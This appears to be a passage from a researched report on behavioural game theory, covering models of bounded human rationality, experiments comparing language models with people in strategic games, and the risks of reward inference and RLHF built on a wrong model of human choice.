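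Models with levels of reasoning predicted better than quantal response equilibrium on some data sets and worse on others. Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive mistakes are separate phenomena, and that a good model needs both. Quantal level-k, which combines them, was the best of the established models on the pooled data, and no other model did significantly better on most of the separate data sets. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy had similar scores, so predictions in these games were about equally accurate whether the model assumed that players expect opponents at a single lower level or at a mixture of lower levels.

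Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried 29 variations on quantal level-k and found a simpler model that did better, a cognitive hierarchy in which everyone makes payoff-sensitive mistakes with the same precision and knows that others do too. It has two adjustable numbers, while quantal level-k has five. For payoffs in US cents, they suggest starting with τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20. With that λ, a person chooses the better of two options 55 per cent of the time when she expects it to pay one cent more, and 88 per cent of the time when she expects it to pay ten cents more.

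Some models with seven or more adjustable numbers scored slightly higher still, but their scores varied more from one division of the data to the next. A model's score on the games used to fit it was also a poor guide to its score on new games. One variation ranked fifth on the games used for fitting but fourteenth on the others. A company that chose a human model by how well it explained last year's customers could easily pick the wrong one.

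### How many people do not think ahead?

Camerer and colleagues recommended an average of τ = 1.5 steps for the cognitive hierarchy model without payoff-sensitive mistakes. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a much lower τ for the same model, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as 0.51 to 0.59 in the introduction and 0.70 to 0.76 in the detailed results. Both ranges are about half the recommended value or less. The discrepancy has little effect in the guessing game, where the best guess against a large group is about 28 for τ = 0.55 and about 27 for τ = 0.73, compared with 22 for τ = 1.5.

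Taken literally, τ = 0.73 means that 48 per cent of people are level-0 players, who choose at random. But in this version of the model only level-0 players make mistakes, so any mistake by a more thoughtful player raises the estimated share of level-0 players. When the model also allows for payoff-sensitive mistakes, the estimate of τ rises to 1.12 and the level-0 share falls to 33 per cent.

A third is still far more than Crawford and colleagues accept. By their count, random choice could describe at most 10 of the 88 people in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, or 11 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because Costa-Gomes and Crawford turned away anybody who failed a test on the rules. Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that researchers should take the possibility of widespread non-strategic play seriously. These differences mean that someone building an AI system cannot copy τ from one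 model into another, or from a screened group to the general public.

### Measuring how much a theory explains

A higher score shows that one model predicts better than another, but not how much room for improvement remains. To measure that, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected enough data to train a neural network as a benchmark (*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, 2025). They used a computer to generate 1,208 games in the same form as Nora and Sam's, with two players, two options each and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. Each game counts as two decision problems, one from each player's side, for a total of 2,416. The researchers recruited 4,900 people online, of whom 4,673 finished and made 93,460 decisions. Each person played 20 games, with a new partner every time, and saw no results until the end. They then received a bonus of one cent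 per point from one randomly chosen game.

The neural network received the payoffs and learned to predict what share of people would choose each option, without any theory of how they reason. Zhu and colleagues used it to define a model's completeness:

completeness = (E_random − E_model) / (E_random − E_network)

E is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares in games held back for testing. E_random is the error from predicting that people split evenly. Suppose E_random is 0.05, the network's error is 0.01 and the model's is 0.03. The model then reduces the error by 0.02, half of the network's reduction of 0.04, so its completeness is 50 per cent. A model with 100 per cent completeness predicts as well as the network, which still makes errors.

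Nash equilibrium reached 22 per cent. A level-1 model with quantal response and risk aversion reached 82 per cent. This model assumes that people expect their partner to pick each option with equal probability, make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them, and prefer safer payoffs. These assumptions account for most of what the network could predict.

The standard models all assume that λ is the same in every game. To find out what was missing, the researchers dropped this assumption and built hybrid models, in which a neural network set λ for each game from its payoffs and the usual formulas turned λ into a prediction. A level-2 model reached 96 per cent when both the player's own precision and the precision she expected of her partner could vary between games. Letting the mixture of levels vary as well raised the figure only to 97 per cent. The number of steps people think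 therefore seems to vary less between games than how reliably they carry out those steps.

In the 96 per cent model, people's own precision averaged 9.28, but the precision they expected of their partners averaged 1.09. They behaved as if other people were far more erratic than themselves. Similarly, in Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates for quantal level-k, level-2 players expected level-1 players to be about a third as precise as they really were.

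### Harder games and larger errors

Zhu and colleagues next looked for the features of a game that made people less precise, and combined them into a complexity index calculated from the payoffs. The index includes how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires, how difficult the trade-offs between options are, how large and varied the payoffs are, and how unequally they are divided between the two players. In games with a high complexity score, people's choices depended less on which option was better.

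The researchers checked the index in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. After each choice, players rated how certain they were that it was their best one. People took longer over complex games and felt less certain about their choices, but the correlations were weak. They were 0.23 for time and 0.24 for uncertainty, so the index accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in time and 6 per cent in uncertainty. Choices again tracked payoffs less closely in complex games, which matters more for prediction.

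An AI system that learns one λ for a person will probably overestimate her on decisions harder than those it learned from and underestimate her on easier ones. If it learns from her choice between two train tickets, for example, it will probably overestimate how well she chooses between two insurance policies. A better system would adjust λ to the difficulty of the decision. Zhu and colleagues caution, though, that real situations rarely come as a table of payoffs, and that people may not know what the possible outcomes are. To apply the index outside the laboratory, someone would first have to write the situation down as a game.

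### Whether a person's level carries over

Zhu and colleagues predicted what share of a crowd would choose each option. Personal assistants and negotiating programs need to predict individuals, and a person's level helps with that only if it stays the same from one game to the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University, who played six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games and four new "undercutting" games.

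In the simplest undercutting game, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. If a player's opponent picks 4 or lower, she wins $10 from him by picking exactly one less. If he picks a number above 4, she wins the $10 by picking 4. A level-1 player picks 4 because it wins against the most numbers. A level-2 player picks 3 to undercut a level-1 player, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone at a higher level picks 1, which is also the equilibrium choice.

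Georganas and colleagues assigned each student a level in each game and calculated how often the same student had the same level in two games. They compared this with the rate expected if levels were drawn at random for every game. They also applied the method to Costa-Gomes and Crawford's original data.

| Games compared | Same level in both | If levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
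| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games against guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Two guessing games, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data | 41.9% | 32.3% |

A student's level in one undercutting game was a useful guide to her level in another. Her level in one guessing game was almost useless for predicting her level in another, and levels in one kind of game predicted levels in the other kind no better than chance. When one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, the order was slightly more likely to reverse in the guessing games than to stay the same.

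Georganas and colleagues also gave the students five short tests, including an intelligence test, a memory test and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores generally did not predict a student's level. Higher levels did not bring higher earnings, either. Level-2 players could expect to earn the most, because most of their opponents were at level 1 and the best response to a level-1 player is to play at level 2.

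The failure matters less for predicting crowds. If 40 people out of 100 think one step ahead in one game and a different 40 do so in the next, the crowd's choices can stay equally predictable, even though knowing who was in the first 40 does not help predict who will be in the second. But the share of each type of player can also change between games. In Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, the share of students who looked like level-0 players ranged from under 1 per cent in one game to 43 per cent in another.

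An assistant that saw Nora think one step ahead in a bidding contest should therefore not assume she will do the same when negotiating her rent. Until it has seen her in similar negotiations, it would do better to use the average for people in her position. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb, triggered by different situations. If so, a model of human behavior also has to predict which rule a situation will trigger, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this reliably.

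### What the defenders reply

Crawford and colleagues suspect that the low correlations come partly from how Georganas and colleagues ran their experiment. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had given players 19 screens of instructions and tested whether they could work out best responses for themselves and their partners. Georganas and colleagues used five printed pages and no test. Players who have not understood the rules will look inconsistent no matter how they reason. Crawford and colleagues also consider the test crucial because people in real life usually understand how their payoffs depend on what they do.

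The original data partly support this reply. Players who had passed the test kept the same level 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.7 per cent for the Ohio students, and their guesses exactly matched the predictions far more often. Their levels also became more stable when Georganas and colleagues estimated each player's level from several games at once, so part of the apparent inconsistency was measurement error. The Ohio students' levels did not become more stable in the same way.

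Even so, 41.9 per cent is not much above the 32.3 per cent expected by chance. Georganas and colleagues say that their instructions explained the payoffs in words, formulas, a graph and worked examples, and that no student reported being confused about them. They think a test that makes people calculate best responses may prompt a kind of reasoning they would not otherwise have used.

Which experiment is the better guide depends on whom a system has to predict. Professional bidders who know the rules of their auction resemble Costa-Gomes and Crawford's players. Someone choosing a mobile phone contract for the first time has not taken a test on it, and her level is probably as unstable as the Ohio students' levels. For both groups, a further point from Crawford and colleagues applies: even if researchers never learn to predict how a model's numbers change with the setting, the estimates still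 describe useful patterns in how people behave.

### A language model trained on ten million choices

Another approach is to drop the levels and learn directly from people's recorded choices. Centaur, a language model presented in 2025, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Given a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, it predicts the person's next choice. In its developers' tests, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than established models did, and it still worked when the story or structure of a task changed. Most of the experiments concerned learning and individual decisions, and the developers still hoped to add economic games, so these results do not show whether Centaur would beat quantal level-k in strategic settings.

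The developers also proposed using Centaur to simulate people, for example to try out an experiment before running it. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices without seeing any of hers. Suppose somebody chooses the left button 50 times, then notices that the right one now pays better and chooses it 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be wrong only once after the first trial. If the same model plays the game by itself and starts with the left button, it will never switch to the right one.

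Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on this kind of task. One option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the next choice better than the original Llama model. When it generated its own choices, it adapted to the swap less than Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison is limited because the "participants" in this task were simulated by a standard learning formula and were not real people.

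The other two tasks used human data. In one, people chose between two options of uncertain value, either once or six times. People with six choices try the less promising option more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a model built for the task, but the choices it generated did not show this pattern. In the other task, which was not in Centaur's training data, people sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Here Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both predicting and generating choices, and it made many more errors than people do.

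The difference between predicting and generating matters for any system that plans ahead. A shop predicting a customer's next click can give its model her latest clicks and correct it after each one. A negotiating program planning ten offers in advance has to predict a customer's answer to the first offer, treat that prediction as fact, and base the next prediction on it. A model like Centaur may be good enough to predict the next click but misleading when used to plan the whole negotiation.

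### First encounters and practice

Almost all of the evidence for the level-based models comes from people's first response to a game. Experimenters changed partners and withheld results because they wanted to see how people think before experience teaches them what works. The way people play can change with practice. Georganas and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Chong, Camerer and Ho in which people played 22 games in a fixed order, and their average level was higher in the second half than in the first. Individual differences partly persisted, as a person's average level in the first half accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the second.

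Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend their model only for games that people play once. They expect equilibrium to have a larger role when people play repeatedly, although they cite an experiment by Frey and Goldstone as evidence that repeated play does not always settle into equilibrium. A system that deals with experienced people therefore has to keep checking whether a level-based model or equilibrium fits their behavior.

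The models are most useful when a system deals with many people in an unfamiliar situation. An auction site that introduces a new bidding format can use them to forecast the spread of bids on the first day, especially if it has data from similar formats. It will be much less certain what any one bidder will do. By the hundredth auction, its first-day estimates may be out of date even for the crowd, and a regular bidder's own record will probably predict her next bid better than any level the site first assigned her.

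## How rational do language models and people expect each other to be?

An auction site can learn how its bidders behave from its own records, but a general-purpose language model usually has no such records. If a tenant asks one whether her landlord would accept a lower rent, its answer depends on what it learned about people in training. The landlord may also negotiate differently if he suspects that software wrote her offer. To predict his response, the model needs a realistic picture of how people behave and what they think of systems like it.

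### Predicting which gamble people choose

Liu and colleagues compared language models with people on 9,831 problems from the large collection of choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. Their standard for rational choice was expected value, which is the sum of the possible prizes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so someone who strictly follows the rule takes that gamble over a certain $4, although many people take the $4.

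The researchers asked the models to predict what one participant would choose, to estimate what share of participants would choose each gamble, and to make the choice themselves as stand-ins for a participant. The first two tasks are prediction and the third is simulation. A system could do well at one and badly at the other. For example, an economist who always maximises expected value may still know that her customers don't.

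The five models, all released in 2024, did not show this kind of knowledge. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.90 for its own choices and 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o predicted that people would choose much as it did, but its predictions and its own choices were both far more rational than the participants' choices.

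Step-by-step reasoning brought the models' predictions closer to expected value but not much closer to people's choices. For GPT-4-Turbo, the correlation with expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while the correlation with people's choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 and the average squared error grew slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16. One reason is that after reasoning, the model gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everybody will choose the same gamble. Without step-by-step reasoning, it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

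GPT-4o was able to make predictions for a less rational chooser. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions followed expected value less closely and were closer to the choices people had made.

The researchers also had the models infer people's tastes from their choices. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, volunteers looked at 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Someone who takes a single red sweet and leaves two others probably likes red more than someone who takes a red sweet when nothing else is on offer. The volunteers' rankings correlated at 0.98 with a calculation that assumes people follow the logit formula and then applies Bayes' rule. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.95 with that calculation and 0.97 with the volunteers' rankings. When the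 items were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with the volunteers fell to 0.87, but this was still higher than its correlation with any of the calculations.

People also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, which makes the models' error hard to notice. If an assistant explains that a customer chose an expensive insurance policy because she worries about floods, a human reviewer will probably find that convincing, even if the customer misread the price table. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish between aligning a model with how people expect others to behave and aligning it with how people do behave, and suggest training separate models for the two purposes.

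Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices between gambles, so nobody knows whether people would have done better than the models. A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich suggests that people would err in the same direction, since its participants predicted that others' choices would be closer to risk-neutral than they actually were. Liu and colleagues suspect that training text contributes to the models' error, because editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication, but they did not test this.

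### Guessing games against students and economists

Unlike a gamble, the guessing game has opponents, so a player who wants to win must estimate how far other people think ahead. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game, each copied from an earlier experiment with people. The versions differed in the target, the number of players and the opponents, who included first-year students, conference audiences, people with high or low scores on a test of careful thinking, and people who were angry or sad. Each model answered each version 50 times.

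The table shows the four 18-player versions for which the original experiments reported an average. The winning number is the target fraction of the human average, ignoring the small effect of the model's own guess.

| Opponents and target | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
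| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed below the human average in 18 of these 20 cases. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often lose by playing "too smart". The experiment did not test this claim, because nobody entered the models' guesses in a game against people.

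The comparison with the human average is also misleading, because anyone who wants to win should guess below that average. A player with a perfect model of the students in the second row would have guessed 24.5, not 36.7. Compared with the winning number, the models guessed too low in 11 cases and too high in 9. Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low every time, usually by a lot. GPT-4o guessed too high in three of four versions. Its guess of 26 against the first-year economists would have been right if they had averaged 39, but they averaged 29, so it seems to have underestimated them.

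All five models guessed lower against more sophisticated opponents, as a good player should. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, guessed 28 on average against people who had scored low on the test of careful thinking and 8 against people who had scored high.

The exact numbers are less reliable for two reasons. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model facing students might have been predicting students, imitating one, or doing some of each. The results also depended on the wording. In the second version in the table, GPT-4o mini's average guess rose from 22 to 34, roughly from a level-2 player's guess to a level-1 player's, when the researchers replaced some of the words with synonyms.

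### A model's own reasoning and its estimate of others

A low guess can mean that a model thinks many steps ahead, that it expects other players to do so, or both. The two-player game helps to separate these explanations because a guess of 0 cannot lose, and a player who sees this can choose 0 without predicting what the opponent will do.

Against first-year students, the five models averaged between 19 and 26 in the two-player game. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all 500 explanations that the models gave in the two-player versions, and it found none that identified 0 as the best choice against any opponent. Llama mostly played well against a conference audience, averaging 0.9, but it didn't give the right reason. The models' own reasoning was at fault, because no estimate of how other people will play would justify choosing a higher number. Most people make the same mistake. In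 the original experiment, 10 per cent of the students and 37 per cent of the conference audience chose 0.

Another way to separate the two is to keep the rules fixed and change the opponents. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the two-thirds game against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you". Each model played every version 50 times. Twenty-one of them guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI.

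A model that guesses 0 against other AI models can follow the reasoning to its end. It guesses 20 against people because it expects them to average about 30. The student groups in the table averaged 29 and 37 in the two-thirds game, so the model overestimates their reasoning slightly, if at all. The other seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, distinguished poorly or not at all between opponents. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 against everyone, and GPT-4.1 nano always guessed 0.

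Kim interprets the lower guesses against AI as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the training text often portrays computers as logical and humans as illogical. It also contains thirty years of research on this game, so a model may remember that a guess of about 20 does well against people, but remembering that number would not help it with Nora's landlord.

A language model's depth of reasoning also varies from game to game. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, used a cognitive hierarchy model with payoff-sensitive mistakes to estimate the average number of reasoning steps, τ, for 22 language models from 2024 and early 2025. For OpenAI's o1, the estimate was 4.7 in a purely competitive game and 0.1 in a game like the prisoner's dilemma.

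o1 is unlikely to be able to think nearly five steps ahead in one game and less than one in the other. The method assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, and in the prisoner's dilemma a single step of reasoning is enough to see that informing gives the higher payoff. A model that cooperates for reasons other than its own payoff therefore looks as if it had not thought at all. Language models sometimes cooperate more than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen comparisons between models and people, includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for humans.

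Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that a language model plays at a level of reasoning it has learned for a type of game and does not work out a new one during play. The evidence comes from six models in one family, Qwen 2.5, which was released in 2024. They range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each model kept to one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, scattered the guesses around the same number but did not produce the separate clusters found in human data.

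In Teo's other game, which lasted ten rounds, four players each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player earned most by contributing nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back, by 0.9 tokens a round in the data Teo used. The models' contributions rose slightly on average. The largest model almost always contributed as much as before even when Teo told it that it was playing the last round. Teo mentions a benchmark in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round, so this rigidity may be a weakness of small, older models.

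### Telling a model its opponent's level, or showing it

Well-known games are also limited as tests because different levels of reasoning often lead to the same choice, as in Nora's flat. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which every level up to at least 9 leads to a different choice. They also altered the familiar games they started from so that a model could not succeed by remembering a published answer.

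In the simplest of these games, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 extra points, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8 extra. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50. A model could guess this pattern after a few steps, so Zhang and Sarkar also built a game for five players in a ring, where the choices from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

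They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out the level from them. A program generated these choices with the logit formula, so they included some mistakes. The table gives the share of exactly right answers, with the past choices drawn at the highest of three precisions.

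| Game | Told the level: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: the other three models | Shown 30 past choices: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction where losers also pay | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum of 20 | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they mostly reasoned well. Claude Sonnet 4.6's individual steps were correct, but it tended to stop one step short against higher-level opponents. At least 91 per cent of its answers were still within one level of the right one.

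Working out an opponent's level from past choices was much harder, especially when those choices contained more mistakes, and success depended heavily on the game. Against level 0 opponents, the models often recognised how the opponent played but still reasoned several steps too far. That error would matter with real people, who rarely think more than two or three steps ahead. The models were right more often when they considered, in their written reasoning, what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 40 per cent of trials where it did this and 19 per cent where it did not, but it did so in only 6 per cent of trials.

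An assistant is nearly always in the harder position because nobody tells it that a user thinks one step ahead. It has to infer this from the user's choices, some of which are mistakes, and it may see far fewer than 30 moves.

In other experiments, whether people or language models did better depended on the game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), leading language models played 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs and won more often than people did. Many of those programs repeated a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time, which makes them easier to predict than a person. In *Not Yet* (2026), humans beat language models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests without seeing how their opponents divide theirs. The people's rules of thumb were better suited to how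 their opponents played.

### Evidence from later in 2026

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and the later evidence is mostly about the choices models make themselves rather than the choices they predict others will make. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models follow expected value more consistently than older ones in realistic risky decisions. This makes them worse stand-ins for people, but a model that follows expected value can still predict that others won't.

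*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines language models that imitate particular people. One task tests for a well-known mistake. If a light turns red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, the best strategy is to always bet on red, but many people bet on red about 70 per cent of the time. Only 30 per cent of the human participants used the best strategy, while every model did. The models differed in how well they imitated human errors in general. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 effects that researchers had found in the human sample, and the others reproduced between 5 and 7.

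In the most recent comparison, *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (November 2026), Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona had eight language models answer in place of people in a spending survey, several economic games and a choice between jobs. They also tested ten decision models, a new kind of AI model that takes a list of options and returns a probability for each, as a model of human behavior should.

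In the games, the language models were better than the four leading decision models at giving the most typical human answer, but the decision models came closer to matching the full range of human answers. The survey asked how households would react to a sudden change in earnings. Most of the language models put too much weight on a few of the seven answers and did worse than a forecast that gave each answer equal probability.

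The job choice shows the same problem. Applicants to a call centre chose between an ordinary office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the share choosing each job shifted gradually, even after the researchers corrected for the quarter or more of applicants who seemed to choose at random. The language models switched abruptly, as the logit formula predicts for someone with a very high λ. The leading decision models reproduced the gradual shift.

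Saxena and colleagues did not include a guessing game, so their study does not update the guessing-game results. Kim's median guess of 20 dates from October 2025 and may not hold for models released since.

### What people expect from a language model

People also have to guess how a machine will play. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude, without learning any results in between. Because every student faced both kinds of opponent, any difference in how they played can't be explained by one group being better at the game.

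The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. Half chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38 per cent chose higher ones, by 7 points on average. The number of students who chose 0 rose from 3 against people to 11 against the models, which accounts for much of the overall difference. Students who had reasoned especially well in other tasks were more likely to choose 0.

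Of the 11 students, six said the language models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everybody would choose the same number and share the prize. The last student expected the two models to cooperate with each other.

In fact, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. The students who chose 0 won anyway, because two thirds of the average was about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In a group of three, 0 beats any two opponents who pick the same higher number. These students were badly wrong about the machines but still won, so the result gave them no reason to change their minds.

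The order of the tasks weakens the result. All the students played against people first, and some may have chosen lower numbers later because they understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, students had already practised on other versions before the game against people, and the gap was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The share of students choosing zero still rose from 6 to 17 per cent in those sessions, although with 54 students this too is statistically borderline. Together with the students' explanations, this increase is reasonable evidence that some people expect more rationality from a machine, but not that people in general do. The experiment took place in April 2024, and people who have used newer models may expect something different.

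### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

A machine can change people's choices without playing against them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle, into an experiment with real money. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The system makes its prediction before she chooses, so her choice cannot change what is in the box.

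Taking both boxes therefore always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B. In the first study, 41 per cent of participants still left Box A behind when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In a larger second study, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent with AI and 15 per cent with a random device. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.4. The experimenters told participants there was a prediction, but there was none.

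Some philosophers defend taking only Box B. If the predictor is good, Box B tends to hold $3 for people who take it alone and nothing for people who take both boxes, so a participant might treat her own choice as evidence of what it contains. On this view, if the predictor is right with probability a, taking Box B alone is worth 3a on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − a), so Box B alone is better only if a is above two thirds. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which makes taking both boxes worth $2.14 and taking only Box B worth $1.86. Some participants surely had more confidence in the AI, but those who took one box did not rate it as significantly more accurate than did those who took both, so the argument from evidence probably does not explain most of their choices.

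Predictions by human experts have this effect too. Naito and Shirado also gave people three short stories, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work, with choices of the same form. Without a prediction, 11 per cent gave up the sure benefit, compared with 27 per cent when an AI made a prediction and 37 per cent when a human expert did. It seems to be enough for people to believe that someone or something can predict what they will do.

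Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the last study, people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. For one group, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. In the fifth round, 31 per cent of this group still took only Box B and earned nothing, twice the share who took only Box B in the earlier study with a random device.

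### When people know they are facing a machine

Almost all the data behind the level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models come from people playing against people. An AI system that relies on these data assumes that people will treat it as they treat each other. Suppose a program has learned from human groups that people average 29 in a large guessing game, so it guesses 19. If the organiser announces that AI systems are taking part and the average drops to 23, as it did among Barak and Costa-Gomes's students, the best guess is about 15. The program guesses too high because its model of people was accurate only before the announcement changed how they played.

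No simple correction will fix this. Subtracting 6 points from every prediction would be wrong for the third or more of students who went higher against the machines, and the students who expected cooperation might behave differently in a game that rewards it. If Nora's landlord learns that software drafted her offer, he might assume it has calculated the lowest rent he would accept and give in early, or he might trust it less and refuse to negotiate, and we can't tell which from either experiment.

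The safest data come from people who know as much about the system as its users will. If a company plans to tell customers that they are negotiating with a program, it should tell its test subjects too. It should repeat the test when public opinion of AI changes or a new model replaces the old one.

After launch, a system's accuracy can rise even if its predictions don't improve. Over the five rounds of Naito and Shirado's last study, the supposed AI's accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent, although it made the same prediction every time. Accuracy rose because participants who kept finding Box B empty started taking both boxes, as predicted. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the system was learning about the participants.

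## What goes wrong when an AI system infers what people want from a wrong model of how they choose?

A system's prediction of a choice can be checked as soon as the person chooses. Reward inference, which works backwards from what people do to what they want, can't be checked this way because nobody can observe wants directly. A system that gets a person's wants wrong may therefore keep predicting their behaviour correctly while acting against their interests.

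### Working backwards from a choice

Suppose a travel assistant needs to learn how much Nora dislikes changing trains. On her usual route, the direct train costs €10 more than the one with a change. The assistant first assumes a rule for how she chooses, here the logit formula with λ = 0.2 when payoffs are in euros. It then calculates how often she would take the direct train, depending on what she wants. If avoiding the change is worth €5 to her, the direct train leaves her €5 worse off, and she takes it 27 per cent of the time. If it is worth €10, she takes the direct train half the time, and if it is worth €15, 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update on her actual choices. If it starts with the three values equally likely and sees her take the direct train on three trips out of four, it gives them probabilities of 8, 34 and 58 per cent. Many systems don't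 calculate these probabilities and instead keep only the wants that make the observed choices most likely, here a value of about €15.50.

But perhaps Nora barely minds changing trains. She takes the direct one because the booking app lists it first and she is usually in a hurry. The assistant's model doesn't account for hurry, so it interprets her choices as a dislike of changing. (A language model might make the same mistake, given how much such models overestimate people's rationality.) More data makes the assistant more confident without making it more accurate. After 30 direct trips out of 40, it is over 99 per cent sure that avoiding a change is worth €15 to her. Its predictions also look good, because she keeps taking the direct train about three times in four. The mistake starts to cost her money when the assistant makes the bookings itself and spends an extra €10 on every trip to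 spare her a change she barely minds.

### Raters who share a mistake

Developers use reward inference on a large scale to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual formula for how scores lead to choices:

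P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is the logit formula for two options, with scores in place of payoffs, so the training assumes that each rater makes quantal responses. Developers usually use the same λ for all raters and comparisons.

The formula cannot represent a mistake that most raters share. For any positive λ, it predicts that a person picks the better answer more than half the time. So if three out of four raters prefer a wrong answer, the best-fitting scores rate that answer higher by 1.1/λ. Choosing a different positive λ changes the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher.

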